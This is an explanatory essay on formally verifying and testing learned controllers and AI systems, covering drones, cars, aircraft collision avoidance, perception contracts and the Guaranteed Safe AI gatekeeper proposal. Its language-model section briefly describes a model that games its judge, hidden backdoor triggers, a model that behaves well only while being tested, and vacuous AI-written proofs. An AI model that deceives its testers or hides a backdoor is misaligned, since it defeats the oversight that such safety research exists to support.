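When a model is too complicated for a verifier, sampled runs can still support a probabilistic guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to design a battery charger. The charger must bring a lithium-ion cell to 90% of its capacity within 80 minutes, without exceeding 4.2 volts or 45 °C. It has to work for cells of different ages, with small manufacturing differences between them.

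The team trained a neural network on a detailed simulation of the cell's chemistry, then ran 100,000 simulated charges from random starting conditions. They found violations, so they divided the starting conditions into eight regions by voltage and temperature and trained a separate network for each. They found no counterexamples in the next check, so the loop ended.

Besides counting successful runs, that check divided the charge level into 20 bands and recorded each run as a sequence of labels, each giving the band and whether voltage and temperature were within their limits. It then collected every stretch of six consecutive labels that occurred in any run, of which there were only 166. Joining stretches that overlap gives a small finite model, which contains all the sampled runs and possibly others. A program proved that every run of this model meets the specification.

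A new charge might still contain a stretch that appeared in none of the 100,000 runs. But 13 of those runs were enough to produce all 166 stretches, which suggests that unseen ones are rare. Given these numbers, a theorem implies with at least 99.9999% confidence that a new charge meets the specification with a probability of at least 99.956%.

At the same confidence, the formula for clean runs would put the failure rate below 0.014%, about a third of the 0.044% that this bound allows. But engineers can use the finite model to check other properties without new simulations. For example, Coppola and colleagues showed that the battery reaches half its capacity within 33.75 minutes, with the same probability.

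The guarantee applies to the simulated cell and to starting conditions drawn from the distribution the team chose. The team leaves tests on physical batteries to future work. The theorem would also apply to charging runs on real batteries if their starting conditions were drawn at random in the same way. At 80 minutes each, 100,000 runs would take 100 chargers about eight weeks. A battery maker could run that many tests, but nobody could collect 100,000 near-collisions with pedestrians on real roads.

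Even then, a million real charges could include more than 400 failures without contradicting the bound.

### A backup that takes over in time

Run-time assurance allows for errors in the learned controller. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the system, but a simpler backup can take over. Engineers verify the backup and the program that triggers the switch, but they don't need to prove the advanced controller correct.

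The guarantee depends on the monitor switching to the backup early enough. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at speed v and its backup can brake at a rate b. The backup needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which is 10 metres if v is 10 metres per second and b is 5 metres per second squared. By this calculation, switching exactly 10 metres from the wall seems early enough.

But suppose the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller is accelerating the drone at 5 metres per second squared. If the drone is 10.01 metres from the wall at one check, the monitor doesn't switch to the backup. At the next check, the drone is about 9 metres away and flying at 10.5 metres per second, so it needs 11 metres to stop. The backup takes over, but the drone still hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second.

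The monitor must therefore consider the worst that the advanced controller could do before the next check. If T is the time between checks and a is the highest possible acceleration, the advanced controller may stay in charge only if the distance d satisfies

d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

The first two terms give the distance covered before the next check, and the last gives the stopping distance from the speed reached by then. With the numbers above, the limit is 12.05 metres. If the switch takes time, T has to include that time.

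This condition gives a proof by induction. If the backup can save the drone at one check, it either takes over immediately or can still save the drone at the next check. The drone therefore never hits the wall, even if the advanced controller is an untested neural network.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies both controllers and the safety requirement, and the compiler generates the switching program. Older systems had no principled way to return control to the advanced controller. SOTER returns it once the backup has brought the robot well inside the safe region, which also prevents constant switching.

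The team tested SOTER on a drone that patrols a city. A standard flight controller with no backup overshot its turns and strayed into obstacles. With SOTER, the drone stayed safe even when the researchers put faults into the advanced controller.

Shielding, a closely related method, checks each action that the learned controller proposes and replaces any that could make the system unsafe. Zheng and colleagues place a Simplex arrangement with switching or shielding at the bottom of their proposed design for vehicles and robots, so that it can intervene when everything above it fails.

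A backup still needs an environment model, but a much smaller one. To apply the formula, we need to know the drone's speed, its distance from the wall and how hard it can brake, but not how the neural network will respond to every image. The remaining assumptions still matter. If a tailwind halves the braking rate, the drone needs about 23 metres to stop instead of 12, and the monitor fires far too late. Desai and colleagues assumed fixed obstacles in known positions, no wind, and accurate estimates of the drone's state. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) lists introspective environment modelling, which would let the robot check some of these assumptions itself, as a planned addition.

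### Is a system with a backup correct by construction?

The system can be correct by construction for safety. The design process guarantees that the whole system meets its safety specification in the environment model, which is what the definition requires. But this guarantee does not depend on the training of the learned component, and would hold even if that component produced random numbers.

The guarantee usually doesn't cover the system's task. If the patrol drone's neural network keeps steering towards walls, the backup will keep taking over, and the drone will avoid crashing but may never finish its route. Falsification is useful here because engineers can search for situations that trigger the backup unnecessarily and train the network to avoid them. With the backup in place, a network failure wastes time instead of causing a crash, so it matters less that the search can't find every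 failure.

The guarantee requires a backup that works. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The induction proves that a system that starts in R stays in R. If R is empty, the theorem is still true but useless, because the system has no state in R to start from. If R is very small, the backup will be in control almost all the time.

A drone can often hover or land if it keeps enough battery power in reserve. A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. Handing control to a person is not always possible either. If a driver needs 5 seconds to take over, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in that time, so the warning would have to come at least 100 metres before the hazard.

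Designers can sometimes create a safe fallback by restricting what the system does. Suppose a pedestrian might step out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. With the same braking rate and checking interval as the drone, a car at 10 metres per second can't be sure of stopping in time. At 9 metres per second, it can stop within 9.95 metres. The monitor can therefore require the car to slow down before it passes the van, whether or not anyone is there.

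If an oncoming car swerves across the line at the last moment, no reasonable speed is low enough to avoid a collision. Seshia suggests that a system whose assumptions fail should fall back on a weaker specification that it can still meet, which here might mean braking to soften the impact. If the specification still forbids every collision, the designer has to assume that such a swerve never happens, and a monitor that detects one can only report that the guarantee no longer holds.

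## Do parts that are each proved correct make a correct system?

Parts that are each proved correct make a correct system if the assumptions in each part's contract hold while the other parts are running, and if the contracts' guarantees together imply the system's specification.

Suppose a car has two parts that must stop it before it reaches an obstacle:

- The distance estimator assumes dry weather. It guarantees that its estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance.
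- The brake controller assumes that the estimate is within 3 metres of the true distance. It guarantees that the car stops in time.

The estimator guarantees an error of at most 2 metres, which satisfies the controller's assumption of at most 3 metres, so the car stops in time in dry weather. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof still assumes dry weather, because nothing inside the car guarantees it.

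If the car is moving at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. The controller allows for an error of 3 metres by braking when the estimated distance to the obstacle falls to 43 metres. If the estimate is 2 metres too long, the car starts braking at 41 metres and stops 1 metre short of the obstacle. If it is 5 metres too long, the car starts braking at 38 metres and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second.

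The reasoning needs more care when each part depends on the other. Suppose the estimator is guaranteed to be accurate only when the car isn't braking hard, because hard braking tilts the camera, and the controller is guaranteed to avoid hard braking only when the estimates are accurate. Both parts could satisfy their contracts while a bad estimate causes hard braking, which causes another bad estimate. To rule this out, engineers can argue one step at a time. The first estimate is accurate because the car starts without braking. Each accurate estimate keeps the controller from braking hard, so the next estimate is accurate too.

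### What a camera network can't guarantee

A neural network that estimates distance from images rarely comes with a guarantee like the one in the example, partly because its errors depend on the scene. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested networks that detect lanes and vehicles and found that errors could grow in rain and fog. A bound that covers all weather may be too large for any controller to tolerate.

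Errors can also cluster in time, since successive images look almost the same. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 1% of images, and the controller can cope with nine misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all of ten given images would be 1 in 10^20. But if glare causes misses in bursts of 20, a burst starts about once every 2,000 images, which is every three or four minutes at ten images per second. Apollo's failure to detect the pedestrian dummy on the test track also lasted at least a second.

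Nobody has proved a bound on such errors either. A proof would need a formal description of which images can arise from each real situation, and no such description exists (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect full verification of perception networks to remain difficult for the foreseeable future (*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*).

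### Verified networks, colliding aircraft

Even in a system without cameras, every part can pass its checks and the whole can still be unsafe, because the checks together may not guarantee safety. One example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype compressed a large table of instructions into 45 small neural networks, which researchers have used to test verifiers ever since.

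A typical property of these networks is that the network outputs a turn command when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verifiers have proved such properties, but each one concerns a single output from a single network. The proofs don't show that a sequence of outputs keeps two aircraft apart.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole closed loop. They assumed ideal conditions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

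Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them. The networks then have a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can simply run them on each one.
2. Divide all possible collisions into groups. The first attempt used about 1.27 million.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Keep only the positions from which the networks would have given the instruction that led to the collision.
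4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

If the search gets back to the start of an encounter, Bak and Tran replay the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, Bak and Tran make the rounding finer and search again. They proved that this process ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

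The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles are the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers.

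Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran required the aircraft to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

The proof applies only if the designers build the rounding into the aircraft. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,000 feet per second could cross the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the proof to cover the time between checks.

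They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the vertical separation was changing, about one batch in 14 contained a collision, and none of the collisions involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

Simulations like these can also hide failures in a favourable average. Assessments of such a system often compare the number of near-collisions with and without it. The system can do well on this measure even if it causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

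### Using the always-right and always-wrong networks in a proof

Dreossi and colleagues suggested that a verifier could turn their search for braking failures into a proof. If the verifier proved the results for both the always-right and the always-wrong classifier, only the region of uncertainty between them would remain. Engineers would then have to divide that region into smaller pieces until they had covered all of it. The team left this to future work.

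Checking only the two extremes may not be enough, because a network that is sometimes right can do worse than one that is always wrong. Suppose a road splits around a barrier, and a car steers left when its network detects a sign and right when it doesn't. If there is a sign, the car passes the barrier on the left with an always-right network and on the right with an always-wrong one. With a network that keeps changing its answer, the car could hit the barrier.

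A proof therefore has to cover either answer from the network at every step, unless engineers can show that consistent mistakes are the worst case. This may be true of a simple brake, where each missed detection only delays braking. But engineers would still need a guarantee about the network's answers in the region of uncertainty.

### Fitting the controller to the network's mistakes

In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) leave the perception program unchanged and search for a controller that works despite the program's mistakes. On a poster about the same project, Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia explain that this is because provably correct perception is not currently achievable.

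Their loop first finds controller settings that work if perception is perfect. A falsifier then runs the controller with the real perception program in a simulator. From the failed runs, the method learns how far perception's estimates can be from the truth in different situations. It finds new settings that work for every estimate within those ranges, and the falsifier tests them again. The loop produces both a controller and the assumption about perception that the controller relies on.

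In one test, a car had to stay in its lane. The steering command was a weighted sum of the car's angle to the lane, which was known accurately, and its distance from the centre, which was estimated from camera images. The first controller gave these weights of 0.5 and 0.8 (ignoring their signs), and the falsifier found failures. In the fifth iteration the weights were 3.93 and 0.63, and it found none. Using only 11 failed runs, the method had reduced the weight on the camera estimate, relative to the weight on the angle, to a tenth of its original value.

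In the other test, a car had to brake for traffic cones, but not so abruptly that the car behind would hit it. The controller used the network's distance estimate only when it was below a threshold, initially 25 metres. But the network sometimes gave an estimate below 25 metres when the cones were much further away, so the car braked too early and the one behind ran into it. In the second iteration, the only failures involved a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones. In the third, the threshold was 16.5 metres and the falsifier found no failures.

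Neither result is a proof, and the learned ranges can be wrong, because the method assumes perception is exact wherever it has no failed runs to learn from.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which errors the rest of the system can tolerate in each state. Astorga and colleagues start from an invariant, such as "the car is inside its lane". The contract allows an estimate if the controller's response to it keeps the invariant true.

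Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it by half of its estimated distance from the centre. If the true position is x and the estimate is x + e, the next position is

x − ½(x + e) = ½(x − e)

This is between −1 and 1 as long as e is between x − 2 and x + 2. In the middle of the lane, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where x = 1, it can be up to 3 metres too far to the right but only 1 metre too far to the left. A single limit for the whole lane would have to be 1 metre, which would reject many harmless estimates.

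Astorga's team used a counterexample-guided loop to find contracts for two real systems, a lane-following vehicle and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. A learning program proposes a formula that fits the network's estimates on a set of labelled images, and a verifier checks whether every estimate the formula allows would preserve the invariant.

A verifier can prove that if perception satisfies the contract, the system is safe, but engineers can only test whether perception satisfies it. Testing this can reveal more than watching for crashes, because it also catches errors that were harmless on a dry road but would have been dangerous on a wet one.

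*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The method fits a contract to sampled estimates and computes everywhere the aircraft could go if each estimate satisfied the contract. If the aircraft could leave the safe approach path, the method divides the starting positions into smaller groups, excludes lighting conditions in which perception works badly, and fits a new contract.

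After 12 rounds, the method had produced a contract under which the aircraft would always land safely. The process also revealed that glare from a low sun could hide the runway markings in otherwise normal light. But only 92.4% of the sampled estimates satisfied the contract. For a drone flying through a series of gates, the figure was 72.4%.

The proof's central assumption is that every estimate satisfies the contract. In thirty simulated landings under the permitted conditions, only about 98.6% of estimates did, so the assumption was false. At roughly 1,000 estimates per landing, that is about 14 violations in an average flight. All thirty landings were still safe. The contract is probably stricter than necessary, but 30 safe landings can only rule out failure rates above about 10%.

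Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extended the method to prove that the aircraft settles close to its intended path. They tested it on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with different lighting and amounts of snow. Here too, sampling could only show that most estimates satisfied the contract.

Miao and colleagues use contracts in reverse while the car is driving. Suppose the network reports a gap of 45 metres, and past errors suggest that the true gap is between 35 and 47. The controller then acts as if the gap were 35 metres. In 45 simulated scenarios where the original system had been unsafe, this method made 33 safe and increased the average completion time in those 33 by only 2.8%. The researchers linked the 12 failures to cases where the true state was outside the predicted range.

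### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

If engineers can prove some contracts and only test others, they need a way to calculate what the combined evidence shows about the whole system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. Each contract has a lower bound on the probability that it holds and a confidence level for that bound. The evidence for a contract can be simulations, an assumption that engineers justify separately, or a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

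If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This allows for the worst case, in which the two never fail at the same time. The confidence levels are multiplied. The bound weakens quickly as a system grows. For 100 parts that each work with a probability of 99.9%, it is only 90%. A proved contract does not lower the bound, because its probability is 1.

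Vin's team used a simulated braking system that must stay more than 5 metres from the car ahead. The system measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. If two of the sensors are within 10 centimetres of the true distance, so is the median, however wrong the third is. The tool therefore doesn't need to test scenes in which both the radar and the laser are guaranteed to be that accurate.

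| Contract | Evidence | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Radar is accurate to 10 cm if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide | Assumed manufacturer's guarantee | 100% |
| Laser is accurate to 10 cm without rain or snow | Assumed manufacturer's guarantee | 100% |
| The filter returns the median | Lean proof | 100% |
| The median is accurate to 10 cm in all other scenes | Simulation | 93.34% |
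| The controller brakes fully when the measured gap is too small | Lean proof | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car as expected | Assumed | 99% |

The sensor guarantees covered 35% of scenes, so the tool spent its full eight hours on the other 65%. This gave a bound of 95.59% for distance measurement over all scenes. Combining that with the 99% for braking gives 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, eight hours gave 91.55%, which the improved method beat in 15 minutes.

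The final guarantee is that in a simulated drive drawn at random from the chosen scenes, the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, so up to about one drive in 18 could still fail. The guarantee applies to cars that start from rest and travel no faster than 5.4 metres per second, and it depends on the assumptions in the table and on an accurate speedometer.

More simulation would not improve the bound much, because only about 0.8 of the 5.41 percentage points missing from it comes from the limited number of tests. About 3.6 points come from measurement errors that the tests found, and 1 comes from the assumption about braking.

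The true failure rate may be much lower, because the tests counted any measurement error above 10 centimetres as a failure, even if the car kept its distance. The 91.55% result was based on the same criterion, so testing the 5-metre rule directly might have given a better bound than either.

The case study also replaces a real camera network with the simulator's true distance plus a small random error, which avoids most of the difficulties of perception. Vin and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for the simulated system.

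Their second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, is a fairer comparison because the baseline tests the whole drone directly. After eight hours, the bound was 99.81% with contracts and 99.61% without, both at 99.9% confidence. The researchers wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took a long time, but Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs, so a mistake by the language model can't produce a false theorem.

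### When one part changes

Retraining a network can invalidate everything engineers have shown about a system. They have to start again if they tested the system only as a whole, but if they wrote contracts for its parts, they may be able to keep most of the argument that it is correct.

Suppose the distance estimator from the start of this section is retrained. If its error is now at most 2.8 metres, the controller's proof still applies, because the controller tolerates errors of up to 3 metres. If the error can reach 3.5 metres, the engineers have to improve the estimator or redesign the controller. A wider margin between the two contracts leaves more room for future changes, but it also makes the car brake earlier.

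If Vin and colleagues replaced the camera network in their braking system, all the Lean proofs would still hold. So would the argument for the 35% of scenes with two guaranteed sensors, because it doesn't rely on the camera. They would only need to repeat the simulations for the other 65% of scenes.

The controllers in Ghosh and colleagues' study would be more vulnerable, because their settings depend on the old perception program's particular mistakes. The braking controller relies on reported distances below 16.5 metres. A new network could be more accurate on average but sometimes report 15 metres when the cones are much further away, and the car would again brake too early.

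When engineers retrain a small network that has a proof, a verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. Take the network from the explanation of bound propagation, F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.75, with x between 0 and 1. Suppose retraining changes ReLU(x) to 1.1 × ReLU(x). The slope that worked before, s = 0.5, now gives

F(x) ≥ 0.25 − 0.1x

The right-hand side is at least 0.15, so F is still positive and the verifier doesn't have to search for a new slope. More simply, the change lowers F by at most 0.1, and the old proof had a margin of 0.25.

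A verifier for a larger network could start from the pieces into which it divided the region last time. It would have to check each piece again but might avoid much of the splitting. Shi and colleagues saved many hours on the drone with lidar by starting from the boxes used in training. Those boxes came from training the same network, so the saving after retraining could be smaller. If the weights change a lot, the old pieces may not help.

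A camera network has no proof to reuse, but engineers can keep their labelled images and test each new version on them. This takes much less computation than simulating whole drives again, but the images must stay out of the training data.

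## Can the approach reach language models and other general-purpose systems?

Language models are far too large for any current verifier, and nobody can write down most of what they should do. The largest network in the 2026 verifier competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the problems involving it allowed only one pixel to change. Most language models are transformers, and the competition's two vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters each. A language model with 3 billion parameters, small by today's standards, is about 40,000 times as large.

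Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for testing software, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal tools can't usefully verify even a model of that size. He also warns against treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, because the proof would then apply to a different model from the one that runs.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads verification over many graphics processors, as developers do when they train language models. This should let verifiers load bigger networks, but the number of cases to check can still double each time they split a neuron.

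### Too many texts to check

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers would, in the worst case, have to try essentially all of these texts, because any text it skipped could be the one on which the model fails.

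A verifier that analyzes the network's internals can cover many inputs at once. One approach is to bound how much the output can change when the input changes, but these bounds multiply from layer to layer. If each of 50 layers can at most double a difference, the bound for the whole network is 2^50, or about a million billion, even if the real effect is tiny. Training the model to be less sensitive would tighten the bound, but a useful model has to respond sharply to some small changes, such as the addition of "not" to a contract, which can reverse its meaning.

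The paper concludes that verification is practical only for a structured set of inputs, such as all texts that fit a fixed pattern. A bank might want a guarantee about every message of the form "pay this amount to this account". Such a guarantee would be useful, but people use general-purpose models because they can type anything, and it would not cover inputs outside the pattern.

It is also hard to specify what to prove. Hatfield-Dodds mentions the property that a token's probability lies between 0 and 1, which is easy to state but doesn't establish anything about safety. People want a guarantee that a model will never help anyone do serious harm, but that property has no formula, for much the same reason that "the image contains a pedestrian" has none. Even if somebody found the formula, current models would probably violate it on some input, so a perfect verifier would return a counterexample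 instead of a proof.

### Testing, retraining and testing again

Developers of language models already use something like the counterexample-guided loop. Testers known as red-teamers act as the falsifier, looking for requests that make the model behave unsafely. The developer uses the failures they find to train the model to respond better, and the testers try again.

The loop uses a judge, either a person or another model, instead of a formal specification to decide whether each answer is acceptable. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, the testers won't report it and training won't remove it. Training can also teach the model to give answers that the judge accepts but that aren't good, just as training on the braking formula can produce a car that satisfies the formula by never moving.

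The loop also has no verifier, so it ends when the testers run out of time or ideas. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

Fresh random tests would at least give a statistical bound on the failure rate. A million test conversations without a failure would put the rate below about three in a million, by the 3/n formula. At 100 million similar conversations a day, that bound would still allow about 300 failures daily. Some users also deliberately search for failures, so their conversations are not a random sample.

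Several layers of protection help less than we might hope, because somebody who keeps trying will look for requests that all of them miss. If two filters each miss one harmful request in a thousand and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in a million, but that figure doesn't apply to requests chosen to get past both.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe two cases in which testing could fail completely. Someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it that is cryptographically hard to find. Or a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only then (deceptive alignment). In either case, the tests would produce no failures to retrain on, so the problem would remain.

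### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a different route. Its 17 authors include Seshia and Abate, whose work on verified control appears earlier, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

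The proposal has the same parts as verifying a braking car, but on a much larger scale. Suppose an AI system plans the flow of electricity through a power line that can carry 100 megawatts.

- **The world model** describes how the system's actions affect everything relevant to safety. Here it might say that existing demand on the line is always between 60 and 80 megawatts. It gives probabilities where people know them and only a range where they don't.
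- **The safety specification** says which effects are acceptable. Here, the load must never exceed 100 megawatts.
- **The verifier** checks the plan against the other two. A plan that adds 15 megawatts passes, because the load can reach at most 95. A plan that adds 25 fails, because the load could reach 105.

The verifier can produce a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computing time. It can check a single plan or a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in every situation.

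This avoids having to verify billions of weights. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI can run any computation, but it must submit a proof with its plan, and the gatekeeper lets the plan through only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof usually takes much less computation than finding one.

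As with the drone's backup controller, the guarantee holds no matter how the AI was trained, but it depends on the accuracy of the world model. For example, if a heatwave pushes demand to 90 megawatts, the approved plan overloads the line.

The specification is easy here because engineers know the line's capacity. To require that a general-purpose system never harms anyone, they would need formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both but say neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, and think society should ideally decide how much risk to accept.

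### Can anyone build such a world model?

Andrew Dickson, one of the best-known critics of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified computer hardware that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed properties of the electronics' design, but it did not guarantee that the rover would land safely.

His other objections concern scale. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a world model would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was about the limit. Researchers would also need data on the body's starting state, and mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes.

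Ammann replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Agustín Martínez Suñé adds that the proposal never relied on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can limit the probability of harm.

Omohundro would choose systems that are easy to verify. To make a DNA synthesis machine safe, he would have a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and have the machine refuse everything else. A program can check a sequence against the list without working out what the sequence does to the human body, but the machine would be no use for research on sequences the board hasn't considered.

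These replies work well for power lines and lists, but they don't show that a useful model exists for most of what a chatbot does. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could construct such a model of human psychology. As with the two-lane road, a model in which the reader may do anything is certainly true, but no chatbot answer would count as safe under it. Assuming that readers behave reasonably would exclude the people for whom a bad answer is most dangerous.

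Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people study the specific threats directly. In the discussion of Ammann's post, he called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another participant replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would soon test the proposal.

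Dickson also asks how we could know that a proof describes the machine in front of us, or the chatbot we reach over the internet. The proponents now treat this as an open research question. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the biggest test of the proposal. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The plan was to use advanced AI, with mathematical safety guarantees, in areas such as energy and supply chains. This was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

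ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition for a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple wrote in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million for this work to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

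ARIA then dropped the next round of projects on physical systems. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, AI had advanced faster than expected, and events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk models from becoming openly available. Open availability matters because a gatekeeper offers no protection from a model that other people can run without it.

The new plan dates from May 2026. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. As of December 2026, ARIA is providing £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to the code on Android devices. Existing projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, can run to their scheduled end, and Ammann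 hopes to return to such systems as the tools improve. The programme ends at the end of 2027.

So if the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for comes, it will probably come first in software. ARIA has good reason to expect some success there. In an earlier US programme, formally verified components, including the small operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attack by testers, even aboard a helicopter. The change of plan leaves the more ambitious half of the proposal largely untested, though it doesn't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible.

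### Verifying what the model writes

The output is easiest to check when it is a computer program. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, divides such a program into the code, a specification and a proof that the code meets the specification.

A program that searches a list for a number should return a position where the number occurs, or −1 if the number isn't in the list. But if the specification requires only that any position returned contain the number, then, as with the parked car, a program that always returns −1 can be proved to meet the specification.

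*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write code from formal specifications and prove that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and 44.2% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs. They succeeded on 26.8% in Lean, probably because they had learned Lean mostly from mathematics.

These figures are more than a year old, and rates have been rising quickly. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in that study. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that verified 92.7% of the 782 problems in DafnyBench.

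The same system was also tested on harder problems from programming competitions. It produced verified programs for 52 of the 100 medium-difficulty problems, but when the researchers translated those programs into Python and ran the competition's tests, only 6 passed. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, although a program that runs out of time may stop before giving one. Translation may have slowed the programs down, but a proof that a program gives the right answer doesn't guarantee that it runs fast enough.

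*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is about failures of AI-written verified code. A programmer can tell Dafny to accept a statement without proof or to skip part of a program, and either instruction can easily make the result worthless. Anyone who accepts code from a language model therefore has to check for such instructions as well as read the specification.

With those precautions, the process produces programs that are correct by construction, even if the language model is unreliable, because the checker rejects bad proofs. A rejected proof can also serve as a training signal, which Dalrymple thinks is harder to cheat than ordinary tests because the proof has to cover every case. Using a verifier to train a general-purpose model in this way would teach it to write provable code, but would not guarantee anything about the rest of its behaviour.

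Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can replace machine learning. Hand-written rules can't recognise a pedestrian or hold a conversation as well as a trained network, no matter who writes them. He also doubts that people would keep using AI only as a tool. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer.

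### When proofs become cheap

The effort of writing proofs has long been the main obstacle to verified software, but that effort is falling fast. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

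The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a similar translation into Lean, which people had expected to take years.

Both projects followed a human proof. Most software has no such proof, so the comparison isn't exact. But AI systems now find new proofs as well as translate old ones, so verifying ordinary software will probably become much less work.

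This helps much less with the weights of a language model. A mathematician's proof explains why a theorem is true, and the agents could follow that explanation. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a network with billions of weights would never give a dangerous answer. If the network sometimes does give one, the agents cannot prove otherwise, however much work they do.

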